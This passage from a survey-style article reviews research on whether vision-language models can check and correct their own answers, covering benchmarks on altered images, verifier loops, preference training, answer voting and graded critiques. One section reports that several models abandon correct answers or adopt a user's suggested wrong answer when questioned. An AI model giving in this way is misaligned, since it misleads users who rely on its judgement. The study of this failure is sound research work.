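Most of these changes happen before anyone has made a false claim, so they aren't cases of giving in to one. For the six models that Park and Kim break down, the table separates changes made before a false claim from those made after it. The last column covers only the right answers that lasted until the third message.

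| Model | Held through all three messages | Changed before any wrong answer was suggested | Adopted the suggested wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 89.0% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.7% | 55.8% | 16.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 2.1% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.1% | 86.3% | 88.4% |

A model that abandons right answers when questioned does not necessarily accept false suggestions. GPT-4.1 mini abandoned more than half of its right answers when someone merely questioned them, but it usually resisted a specific false suggestion. For Gemma-3-4B and the two Haiku models, the last column covers only a minority of answers, and nobody knows how the models would have done on the rest. Park and Kim say that running all three messages regardless of earlier changes would fix this.

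Steadiness had little to do with accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B was the steadiest of the 42 models but got 61.1 percent of the questions right at first, compared with 66.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect steadiness score and a fix rate of zero, so a high steadiness score isn't evidence of good checking.

These figures have two limitations. Park and Kim ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, and longer reasoning might make answers steadier. Also, even the mild request is a new user message, which slightly implies that the first answer was wrong and may change how much the model uses the image.

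### Wrong answers that survive a second look

High break rates are only part of the problem. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used questions that models rarely answer correctly at first, so there are few right answers to break. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg, an Adidas logo a fourth stripe or a flag an extra star, and asked models to count. They also included optical illusions with the usual answer reversed, and grids with one odd cell.

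Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100 percent on a check with unaltered images. On altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05 percent, and about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. Their average accuracy was 2.12 percent on images of animals with an extra leg.

When Vo and colleagues then asked each model to double-check and give a final answer, average accuracy rose to 19.75 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved the most, from 16.59 to 20.86 percent, while o4-mini rose only from 20.25 to 20.61 percent. Telling the models at the outset to rely only on what was visible raised the average slightly less, to 18.92 percent.

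By the break-even rule, this is close to the easiest case for revision, because at 17 percent accuracy the fix rate needs to be only about a fifth of the break rate. A gain of 2.7 points means that the models fixed only about 3 percent of their wrong answers if they broke none of the right ones, and about 5 percent if they broke a tenth.

The models also repeated their mistakes consistently. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on each question, the most common answer came up 93 percent of the time, and at least one of the five attempts was right for only 27 percent of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 91 percent. A request to check is unlikely to help if a model is confident in a wrong answer and would give it again.

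Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a very small open model. The classifier could distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals 95 percent of the time. The full model was right only 50 percent of the time, which is chance, and its answer was "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. At least in this model, the encoder's output contained information about the extra leg, but the answer didn't reflect it. This casts some doubt on the idea that a second look should help when the image tokens already hold the evidence.

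These errors probably differ from the caption examples in where the expectation comes from. In a caption, the preceding words help suggest the false word, and a fresh question removes them. Here the animal itself triggers the expected number of legs, and it is still in the picture when the model checks again. Removing the background, and for animals everything but the legs, raised average accuracy across all the tasks by 21 points, which fits this account.

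Vo and colleagues tested a blunter hint on two models. They showed them labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5 to 60.8 percent. The share of o4-mini's answers giving the usual number fell from 97 to 13 percent, but its accuracy reached only 8.3 percent, because most of its answers now gave some other wrong number.

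### Newer models on altered images

GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 30.72 percent on Vo and colleagues' test. Most of its improvement came from chess boards, where it scored 84.7 percent, while it scored only 4.8 percent on animals. Grok 4 averaged 17.71 percent. GPT-5's counting score was 15.1 percent on a similar set of altered images in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), compared with 93.2 percent on the originals.

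The best evidence for 2026 models comes from a different test of the same kind. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of normal and altered images and tested 16 models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on normal images to 49.5 percent on altered ones. Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9 to 47.5 percent, and the best model, the open Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6 percent on the altered images. People scored 97.5 percent. Most of the questions offered four options, so the scores are not directly comparable with Vo and colleagues', but an open-ended version gave a similar average of 46.8 percent.

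Alzahrani and colleagues also warned the models that some images had been altered and told them to count only what they saw, which added 4.3 points. Letting four open models reason before answering added 3.8. Both changes applied to the first answer, so these gains don't measure revision, but they are about as large as the gain from double-checking in 2025. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which is further evidence that the expectation comes from recognising the picture.

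Training can shift these answers somewhat. Two small Qwen2.5-VL models in *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) scored 0 percent on Vo and colleagues' altered animals, though they counted almost perfectly on a version of the task without misleading expectations. After training on simple drawings of animals with various numbers of legs, they scored between 22 and 35 percent on the altered animals. They improved little on other kinds of object.

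### Whether the right words can unlock correction

*ESC* (Emotional Self-Correction) claims that models already have the ability to correct themselves and that emotional language can bring it out. Its method adds a second model, Gemma3-12B by default, as a verifier. If the verifier accepts the first answer, the process ends. Otherwise, the original model receives the image and question again with a message expressing an emotion, and writes a new answer. The verifier then chooses between the two answers.

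None of the reported image scores fell, and most rose a little. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained between 1.1 and 1.7 points on POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects, and 0.6 on MMStar. Its largest gain was on MMVP, a set of 150 pairs of easily confused images. It got both images right in 26.0 percent of the pairs, up from 18.7 percent, or 11 more pairs.

Qwen2-VL-7B improved much more, from 50.8 to 80.4 percent on the hardest version of POPE, but its starting point is suspect. Its initial F1 score, which combines how many of the objects the model finds with how often its "yes" is right, was 3.4 out of 100, so it had almost never given a usable "yes". Khayatan and colleagues got mostly correct answers from the same model on questions of this kind. The loop here seems to have repaired a faulty set-up more than it corrected visual mistakes.

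The other scores may have held up because a right answer is replaced by a wrong one only if the verifier rejects it, the new answer is wrong, and the verifier prefers the new one. If those chances were 20, 30 and 40 percent (made-up figures), this would happen to 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 2.4 percent, of right answers. He and colleagues' models had no such protection. Their LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 50.5 to 43.0 percent on RealWorldQA with the best of the four prompts, while the same model in *ESC* rose from 53.6 to 53.9. The verifier could account for the whole difference. Emotional wording can affect only the second step, the quality of the new answer.

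To isolate the effect of wording, *ESC* compares several messages with the same verifier on VLSafe, a set of harmful requests with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 71.6 percent of the requests at first and 69.1 percent with the verifier alone. The rate fell to 54.4 percent with a remark that the task mattered to the user's career, 49.3 percent with a plain instruction to review the answer, and 31.2 percent with the emotional message. These differences are good evidence that the wording matters on VLSafe. Verifiers with only 3 or 4 billion parameters did nearly as well as the default.

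The test on harmful requests is poor evidence about checking an image. Every request in it is harmful, so a model that simply becomes more reluctant will improve. The test measures f but not b, because it has no harmless questions on which extra refusals would count as breaks. The reasoning of another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, did become more cautious after emotional messages, but caution doesn't help much with tasks such as counting legs in an image. For the image tests, *ESC* compares the full system only with the unaided model. A run with the same verifier and a plain request to answer again would show whether emotion adds anything on those tests.

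### Training on good and bad corrections

After corrections failed in their experiments, He and colleagues argued instead for improving the model's first answer. They argue that its attempts at revision can be used as training data for this, even when the revisions do more harm than good.

The missed-details prompt was run on 26,981 questions, and only the cases in which an answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong were kept. Each case gives a pair of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The right answer is the second in the chair example and the first in the horse example. The number of pairs per model ranged from 738 for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 4,797 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

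The training method was direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. For a good response $R_c$ and a bad one $R_r$, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(R_c)}{\pi_0(R_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(R_r)}{\pi_0(R_r)}\right]\right)$$

π(R) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response R, given the question and image, and π₀(R) is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original state. The loss shrinks as the good response becomes more likely than it was before training and the bad one becomes less likely.

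The trained models answered once, without being asked to check. Across eight tests, the average gain ranged from 1.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 1.9 for MiniCPM. The gains were about as large on the three tests from which no training questions were taken, so the models had probably learned more than patterns specific to particular benchmarks. Ordinary training on the good responses alone gained 0.6 to 1.3 points, so the bad corrections also helped, though often less than the good ones.

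The model generated all the responses, but He and colleagues used the answer key to decide which response in each pair was good, a decision the models had been unable to make reliably themselves. Their description of this as improvement without external feedback is therefore true only of the responses.

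## The same model as writer and as verifier

Self-critique can help only if a model judges statements better than it writes them. Otherwise its judgments add nothing to the first draft, and revising based on them will remove some errors and introduce others.

Text-only models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference usually called the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) offer a simple reason for it in *The Future of Facts*. To answer "What is the capital of France?", a model has to choose each word from its whole vocabulary and can go wrong at each one, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" needs only a yes or a no. When they taught invented facts to eight open models, the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it.

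A yes-or-no question is also easier to guess correctly, so Davidson and colleagues compare a verifier with one that always gives the more common answer. If one statement in ten is false, accepting every statement gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a verifier must do better than that to be useful.

### Asking about one object at a time

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same gap in image captions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO photographs and used the CHAIR word list to find the objects it invented. For each one, they asked the same model a direct question, such as "Is there a clock in the image?", and deleted the object if the model answered no. Caption-level CHAIR fell from 49.0 to 36.0 percent, and object-level CHAIR from 14.3 to 9.3 percent.

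In one example from the experiment, the model described a clock on the wall where there was none, then correctly denied it when asked. When the model writes a description, it has to choose a next word, and "clock" fits a sentence about a room. It only has to be more likely than the alternatives. A direct question already contains the word "clock" and leaves out the sentence about the room, so any information about clocks in the image tokens bears directly on the choice between yes and no. This is a plausible explanation of why a direct question weakens the language prior, but the experiment measured only the verdicts, not their cause.

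The drop in CHAIR is a best case, because Chen and colleagues asked only about objects they already knew to be absent. The model therefore could not mistakenly delete an object that was present. A model that answered "no" to every question would have brought CHAIR down to zero.

Even so, the model rejected only about 39 percent of its hallucinated objects and confirmed the rest. Of every 100 objects in the captions, 14.3 were false, and deleting about 5.5 of them gives the final rate of 9.3 percent. Khayatan and colleagues found that the same model rejected plausible absent objects 54.6 percent of the time. The images and prompts were different, but a lower figure makes sense here, since the objects a model hallucinates are presumably the ones it is most likely to confirm.

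### What deletion costs

Suppose a caption makes 20 claims, 2 of them false, and a verifier catches 70 percent of false claims but wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. If the model deletes everything flagged, it removes 1.4 false claims and 1.8 true ones on average. The remaining caption has 16.8 claims, of which 0.6 are false, so the share of false claims drops from 10 percent to 3.6 percent.

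The caption would score much better on a measure like CHAIR, even though the verifier removed more true content than false. The verifier also made 2.4 wrong decisions, compared with 2 for accepting the whole caption, and by Davidson and colleagues' standard it is worse than no verifier.

Let q be the share of claims that are false, d the share of false claims that the verifier catches, and e the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Deletion removes more false claims than true ones only if

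$$\frac{d}{e} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

This has the same form as the break-even rule for revised answers. When a tenth of the claims are false, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false-alarm rate. But the share of false claims in the caption falls whenever the catch rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, so almost any verifier that does better than chance will improve a score that ignores lost detail.

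In Chen and colleagues' captions, about 86 of every 100 objects were real. If the model had wrongly denied more than 6.4 percent of those, it would have deleted more real objects than false ones. Khayatan and colleagues' models made errors on roughly 4 to 8 percent of their easier questions, which asked about objects in the image and randomly chosen absent ones. Self-checking could therefore delete as many real objects as false ones, although an object that the model has just named correctly is probably easier than average to confirm.

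Losing some true details to remove false ones may still be worthwhile. Someone who relies on a caption to identify a medicine might gladly give up two true details to avoid one false one. Flagged claims also don't have to be deleted. In TIGER, the model looks at a flagged claim again and may keep it.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Chen and colleagues then trained models to write in line with such verdicts. In their method, OSCAR, the model writes a description one sentence at a time, generating several candidates for each. Monte Carlo tree search explores the possible continuations, giving more computation to those that have scored well so far.

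Each continuation receives two scores. The first is the probability the model gives to "no" when asked, with the image in view, whether the new sentence mentions an object that isn't in the image. For the second, the model finishes the description and a program compares the objects in it with the dataset's object labels. Any absent object makes this score zero. Otherwise, the model rates the description from 0 to 10 for logic, fluency and redundancy, and the rating is scaled to between 0 and 1. The search adds the two scores and passes the total back to earlier sentences, so a sentence that looks harmless but tends to lead to a later hallucination loses value.

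Direct preference optimization then trains the model to favour the best complete description over the worst, and the best sentence at a given point over the worst alternative. The retrained model writes new descriptions for the next round. Over three rounds, caption-level CHAIR fell from 49.0 to 27.6 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.8 to 5.4 percent for the 13-billion-parameter version.

The captions lost some true detail. On AMBER, the share of objects in the image that the captions mentioned fell from 49.6 to 45.7 percent for the smaller model and from 50.9 to 47.6 percent for the larger one. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell proportionally much more, from 7.6 to 4.5 percent for the smaller model and from 6.4 to 2.6 percent for the larger one.

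This result depends heavily on the object labels. In a test with one round of training on the 7B model, the search and the model's sentence-level verdicts lowered CHAIR only from 49.0 to 45.6 percent. The search and the label-based score, without the verdicts, lowered it to 44.0 percent, and all three together lowered it to 32.0 percent. The verdicts clearly helped in combination, but the method is less purely self-supervised than its description suggests. The verdicts may be weak partly because the question covers a whole sentence rather than one object.

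The 7B model's judging improved too, though less than its writing. Its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 72.2 to 75.8 percent, while its F1 score on POPE barely changed, from 85.87 to 86.22. Much of the improvement in its captions therefore probably came from bringing its writing closer to its existing ability to judge. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 descriptions by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raised the share of its AMBER responses with hallucinations from 31.2 to 62.7 percent. The same number of descriptions chosen by OSCAR cut the rate to 15.4 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that a weak model cannot detect the details that a strong model describes, so it learns to guess them. Longer captions might also explain some of the increase in hallucinations.

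### Choosing among answers to geometry problems

A model can also choose among several finished answers. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had six small open models answer each question four times, then read all four responses and pick the best. They compared this with majority voting, which takes the most common answer and requires no judgement. Five of the six models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and often leads to longer reasoning that includes some checking.

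The first test was a set of 754 geometry questions from GeoQA, each with a figure. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | One answer | Own pick, image shown | Own pick, image withheld | Majority vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
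| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

When the image was shown, voting beat the model's own pick for four of the six models. For the other two, Qwen2-VL-2B and R1-VL-7B, the two methods differed by two or three questions.

A random pick would score about as well as a single answer. Three models gained between 2 and 5 points over that baseline by using their own judgement, and VL-Rethinker gained nothing. The VLAA-Thinker models did worse than random, which is hard to explain by poor judgement alone. Wu and colleagues observed that these models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing a response, so their low scores seem to reflect a failure to follow the instruction more than an inability to recognise a good answer.

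The case for voting is stronger on MathVista, a mixed set of 1,000 questions about diagrams, charts and photographs. Wu and colleagues used it to test the five models trained with reinforcement learning, first with four answers per question and then with eight.

| Model | Own pick of 4 | Same, image withheld | Vote of 4 | Own pick of 8 | Same, image withheld | Vote of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
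| R1-VL-2B | 39.2 | 40.9 | 52.7 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| R1-VL-7B | 59.3 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 50.3 | 52.1 | 66.2 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 65.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 75.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |

Voting won in every row here, and also for all five models on GeoQA with eight answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows the same pattern on MathVista in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026). It scored 57.9 percent with one answer, 58.2 with a vote among four answers and 55.7 when it picked the best of its own answers. Training it as a verifier raised the last figure only to 56.4. But on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, the trained verifier beat the vote, 49.9 to 48.6 percent.

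Wu and colleagues also claim that the verifier performs better without the image, but their results don't support this in general. On GeoQA with four answers, withholding the image helped only the two VLAA-Thinker models, which often failed to choose an answer. Across all 21 comparisons, withholding the image helped in ten, hurt in ten and made no difference in one, with an average change of about a tenth of a point. It is still odd that the image helped so little. The written solutions probably describe much of the figure, so the verifier may be comparing texts. Experiments that swap the image for another can test this more directly.

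Voting can't recover a right answer that most of the attempts missed. It would help little with Vo and colleagues' five-legged animals, where the models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. It is also hard to apply to captions, because no two are the same.

### Second thoughts during reasoning

Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes interrupt their reasoning to write something like "Wait, I made a mistake". Researchers call this an "aha moment" and have often taken it as a sign of self-correction. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to find responses that backtracked or checked an earlier step, and measured how often those responses were correct.

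The accuracy of such responses ranged from 28.1 percent for R1-VL-2B to 65.5 percent for VL-Rethinker-7B. For three models, this was 2 to 5 points above their best overall score on GeoQA, and for two it was about 3 points below. Wu and colleagues conclude that aha moments bring no measurable gain. That is a fair reading of the averages, but a model may well backtrack more often on hard questions, in which case similar accuracy would hide a real benefit.

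They also checked how often, when the selected answer was wrong, a discarded response contained both an aha moment and the right answer. This happened for 2.7 percent of those questions with R1-VL-2B and 19.5 percent with VL-Rethinker-7B. They describe these rates as low. The second seems fairly high to me if the aim is to judge the verifier, since a better choice among existing responses could have corrected nearly a fifth of the model's errors.

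When a model does reconsider, it may recheck its argument and not the image. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, split the reasoning of several models into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to label two kinds of reflection. Visual reflection covers remarks such as "Let me double-check the image", and verbal reflection covers doubts about a step in the argument. Verbal reflection peaked in the middle of the reasoning, while visual reflection declined steadily from the start.

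This decline could be harmless, because a model that has read a figure correctly doesn't need to keep going back to it. Jin and colleagues therefore used mosaics to hide parts of the images that the models needed to answer correctly. The models then wrote more reflections of both kinds, but they seldom refused to answer. OpenAI's o3 did better in one example, where it zoomed in on the hidden area, couldn't read it and refused to answer.

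Similarly, as Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote, its attention shifted increasingly from the image tokens to its own reasoning. Some of this shift would happen anyway because the text grows while the image stays the same size. But the scores also suggest that long reasoning is a poor way to check what a picture shows. Jin and colleagues tested models mostly from 2024 and 2025 and found that reasoning before answering raised scores on mathematical tasks by an average of 6.1 percent but lowered them by 4.8 percent on counting and 4.6 percent on locating objects.

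### Naming a marked region

In *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared an open request to review an answer with a yes-or-no question. The model had to name what was in a specified region of a crowded scene, such as a sink in a bathroom. The scenes were 100 images from ADE20k, which has 150 categories, and 100 from COCO.

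The open request was "Carefully review and refine your answer". Liao and colleagues counted a changed label as a verdict that the first label was wrong. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5 and ViP-LLaVA judged their own labels correctly only 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss.

In the yes-or-no version, the same model decided whether the proposed label fitted. It received an image that was cropped to the region, had the region marked with something like a red circle, or both. The table gives the F1 score of the verdicts.

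| Model | Open request | Yes/no, crop without mark | Yes/no, mark only | Yes/no, crop and mark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.1 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| ViP-LLaVA-13B | 48.2 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 59.6 |
| CogVLM | 21.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 39.8 |

Every yes-or-no version beat the open request. Marks worked best for ViP-LLaVA, whose training had included marked images, and a plain crop worked best for the other two models. But no yes-or-no version used the original image, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a simpler question from that of a clearer view.

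Liao and colleagues then used these verdicts in a loop. If the verifier rejected a label, the model tried another. In one example, it went from "toilet" to "bathtub" to the correct "sink". The table gives accuracy on ADE20k after three rounds. In the last column, the verdicts came from the human labels, so they were always right.

| Model | First answer | Open request | Own yes/no verdicts | Perfect yes/no verdicts |
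|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.9 | 28.5 | 39.3 | 51.6 |
| ViP-LLaVA-13B | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.4 | 50.5 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

The open request lowered accuracy for every model, while the model's own verdicts raised it a little. Some of that difference comes from which answers can be revised, not from better judgement. The open request allows any answer to be revised, whereas the yes-or-no loop keeps accepted answers unchanged, much like the verifier in *ESC*.

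The distance to the last column roughly measures how far the models' judgement fell short. Their own verdicts achieved between 3 and 38 percent of the gain from perfect verdicts. Results on COCO were similar, except that CogVLM gained about a point from the open request. Even perfect verdicts did not produce perfect labels, because a model that learns its answer is wrong still has to find a better one. Even when Liao and colleagues told the models the correct category, LLaVA-1.5 gave the right label only 94.8 percent of the time and ViP-LLaVA only 75.0 percent.

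### Why objects and geometry give opposite results

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues compared self-checking with leaving the caption unchanged, while Wu and colleagues compared it mainly with a vote. If Wu and colleagues had used only the single answer as their baseline, half of their models would have seemed to benefit from self-checking on GeoQA. Voting might also work less well on captions, because most of the hallucinated mentions in Zheng and colleagues' study concerned objects that recurred across prompts, and a vote over several captions would probably keep many of them.

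The tasks also differ in what advantage the verifier has over the writer. A verifier asked about a clock has one object to look for and no longer sees the sentence that suggested it. A geometry question already says what to find, so checking the answer is no narrower a task than producing it. To check that an angle is 35 degrees, the model has to read the same figure and go through much the same steps. If it misread which lines were parallel the first time, it will often do so again, and its input now includes a written solution based on that misreading.

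Davidson and colleagues make a related distinction between factual and computational gaps. A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, similar to the difference between writing "clock" unprompted and answering a question about one. A computational gap exists where a solution is easier to check than to find. The logic puzzles in Stav and colleagues' study had this gap, and self-correction worked well on them. A single number read off a diagram is usually no easier to check than to find.

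On this account, a vision-language model should verify well when it can check the answer with one direct look at the image, and poorly when it has to repeat the reasoning. Region labels fall between these cases. One look may be enough to tell a sink from a toilet, but perhaps not to tell apart grass, field and hill, which are separate categories in ADE20k. Vo and colleagues' results with altered animals show that even a direct question isn't always enough.

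Newer models are better at judging figures, at least those made by someone else. *SciGen-Verifier* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,350 scientific images, including circuits, graphs and geometric constructions. In some cases, the drawing or the problem had been altered so that the two no longer matched. GPT-6 Astra gave the right verdict 75.7 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.9 percent and Qwen3.8-Max 86.0 percent. When the models also had to say how to fix a faulty drawing, the scores fell to 53.6, 54.9 and 64.8 percent. None of these models had made the drawings, so the results don't show how well they would catch their own mistakes.

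### Judging a drawing against its prompt

Some models can both draw images and read them, so they can check their own images against the text that prompted them. Reading seems to be the stronger skill. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Image answered 94.6 percent of world-knowledge questions correctly in words but only 62.6 percent when it had to draw the answer, although it did slightly better with drawings on image-editing instructions. *UniCorn* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used this gap to train a model called BAGEL. The model wrote prompts, drew eight images for each and scored them itself, and training on data built from the best ones improved its results on six image-generation benchmarks. The form of the question also matters. In *UniGen* (Tian, Gao and colleagues,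 2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters drew 20 images per prompt and kept the four it judged best. A single yes-or-no verdict on the whole image left its score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, at 0.74. Separate questions about each detail raised it to 0.75, and step-by-step checking raised it to 0.78 after some extra training with answers from a larger model. Without that training, step-by-step checking brought no gain.

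## Critiques graded by human annotators

A verdict on a single object or label is easy to score. But in a critique-and-refine loop, the critic has to find the faulty statement in a longer text and explain the fault well enough for the model to fix it. To grade such critiques, researchers need texts in which people have already marked the errors.

### VISCO: steps, verdicts and reasons

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses questions about images from 18 existing datasets. Some test reasoning in areas such as maths and science, and others test perception, such as reading text in an image or avoiding hallucinations. Seven vision-language models answered with up to five sentences of reasoning and a final answer. Three trained annotators then marked each sentence, or step, as correct or incorrect and explained the errors. The benchmark contains 1,645 answers and 5,604 labelled steps.

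A critic sees the image, the question and the answer. It gives a verdict on every step, a reason for each step it rejects, and a verdict on the final answer. The scores are again F1 scores. Here precision P is the share of the critic's objections that are justified, and recall R is the share of the real errors that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each critic gets one F1 score for final answers, one for steps and one for explanations. An objection counts toward the explanation score only if its reason matches the annotator's. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), which drops sharply if any one is low. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 30.7, 23.0 and 1.3, so its overall score is 9.8, while an ordinary average would be 18.3. When people compared 200 pairs of critiques, the geometric mean matched their preferences better than the ordinary average.

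GPT-4o, which is also one of the models under test, judges whether two explanations match, so the grading is not entirely human. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 80 of 100 explanations they checked by hand.

In a second task, the model reads an answer and a critique of it, then writes a new final answer. The score is the correction gain, which is the fix rate minus the break rate. By the break-even rule, a positive gain doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

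### People, GPT-4o and the smaller models

The VISCO leaderboard lists 24 models. The table shows some of them, with the three F1 scores, the overall score and the correction gain.

| Critic | Answers | Steps | Reasons | Overall | Gain, own critique | Gain, human critique |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 100.0 | 90.6 | 71.4 | 86.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 57.2 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 28.8 | 76.2 |
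| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 58.1 | 37.6 | 51.3 | 25.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.6 | 51.2 | 32.0 | 45.0 | 24.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49.2 | 41.9 | 25.5 | 37.4 | −2.1 | 31.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 47.1 | 42.0 | 22.2 | 35.3 | −10.2 | 33.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 37.1 | 31.1 | 11.0 | 23.3 | 5.4 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 44.6 | 33.6 | 6.9 | 21.8 | −8.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 29.4 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 11.4 | −11.7 | 34.8 |
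| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 21.8 | 15.7 | 1.2 | 7.5 | −17.9 | 2.3 |

The human score somewhat overstates human ability. It comes from one trained annotator who checked 265 answers and was given the correct final answers, so the 100 in the first column was guaranteed. Knowing the final answers must also have helped with the steps. Even so, GPT-4o scores more than 30 points lower on both steps and reasons, and the answer key is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

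Random guessing gets an F1 score of 37.9 on answers and 32.0 on steps, and many of the models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored lower. They may have scored lower because they rarely flag errors. A model that flags few errors gets a low F1 score even if most of its flags are correct, whereas random guessing flags half of all items and so finds about half of the errors.

Of the 22 models with correction results, nine had a negative gain when they used their own critiques. Most of these were small models, and DeepSeek-VL-7B did the worst. But larger models did not always do better, since LLaVA-OV-72B lost 10.2 points while Qwen2-VL-7B gained 5.5. Training a model to evaluate answers did not guarantee a gain either. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained this way, gained 15.4 points, but its 7-billion-parameter version lost 11.4.

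With a human critique, GPT-4o's gain rose from 28.8 to 76.2. *VISCO* concludes that critique is the main bottleneck, and the size of the jump supports this. However, a human critique identifies which answers to leave alone, and its explanation may contain the solution. If an annotator writes that a sign reads 45 and not 54, the model has little left to work out. Even with this much help, DeepSeek-VL-7B gained only 2.3 points, which suggests that some models can't use a good critique.

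GPT-4o was often correcting the work of other models, so its gain of 28.8 may come largely from answering the question again and doing better, rather than from its critiques. When an ablation in *VISCO* removed the reasoning steps and left only the final answers to criticise, GPT-4o's gain fell only to 26.4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 25.6. Having each step to examine seems to have added little for these two models.

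InternVL2-8B judged final answers better without the reasoning, with an F1 score of 47.3 instead of 37.1. A plausible chain of reasoning may make a weak critic more likely to accept its conclusion. That would fit the worry that a flawed caption can mislead the critic reading it, although the ablation didn't test this explanation directly.

### Three ways a critique goes wrong

VISCO found that model critics often miss errors of perception. GPT-4o's F1 score for explanations was 43.5 on reasoning tasks but 34.0 on perception tasks. People did better on perception (76.4) than on reasoning (66.8). It takes a person less effort to see that a chair is green, not blue, than to follow someone else's algebra. InternVL2-76B had a wider gap than GPT-4o, with its F1 score for final answers falling from 47.3 on reasoning tasks to 22.9 on perception tasks.

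Critics also often fail to flag wrong steps, as ChatGPT did with maths answers in *Self-Refine*. A critic like this does little damage in a revision loop, but it leaves the errors uncorrected.

Once a critic has found an error, though, it tends to treat later steps as wrong too, as if the error had spread. Suppose the first step misreads a bar in a chart as 40 when it is 30, and the next correctly says that the tallest bar is blue. The second statement doesn't depend on the first, but the critic may reject both. Critics do this even though the prompt in *VISCO* explicitly tells them to evaluate each step in isolation. If a reviser deletes whatever the critic flags in a caption, it would then remove true details near a false one.

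### LookBack

The same researchers designed a procedure called LookBack to make the critic return to the image. It uses one model throughout and has three stages:

1. For each step of the reasoning, the model writes questions about the separate facts that the step relies on.
2. The model answers each question from the image alone, without the reasoning in its input. It also answers the original question afresh.
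3. The model receives everything, including the reasoning and the new answers, and writes its critique.

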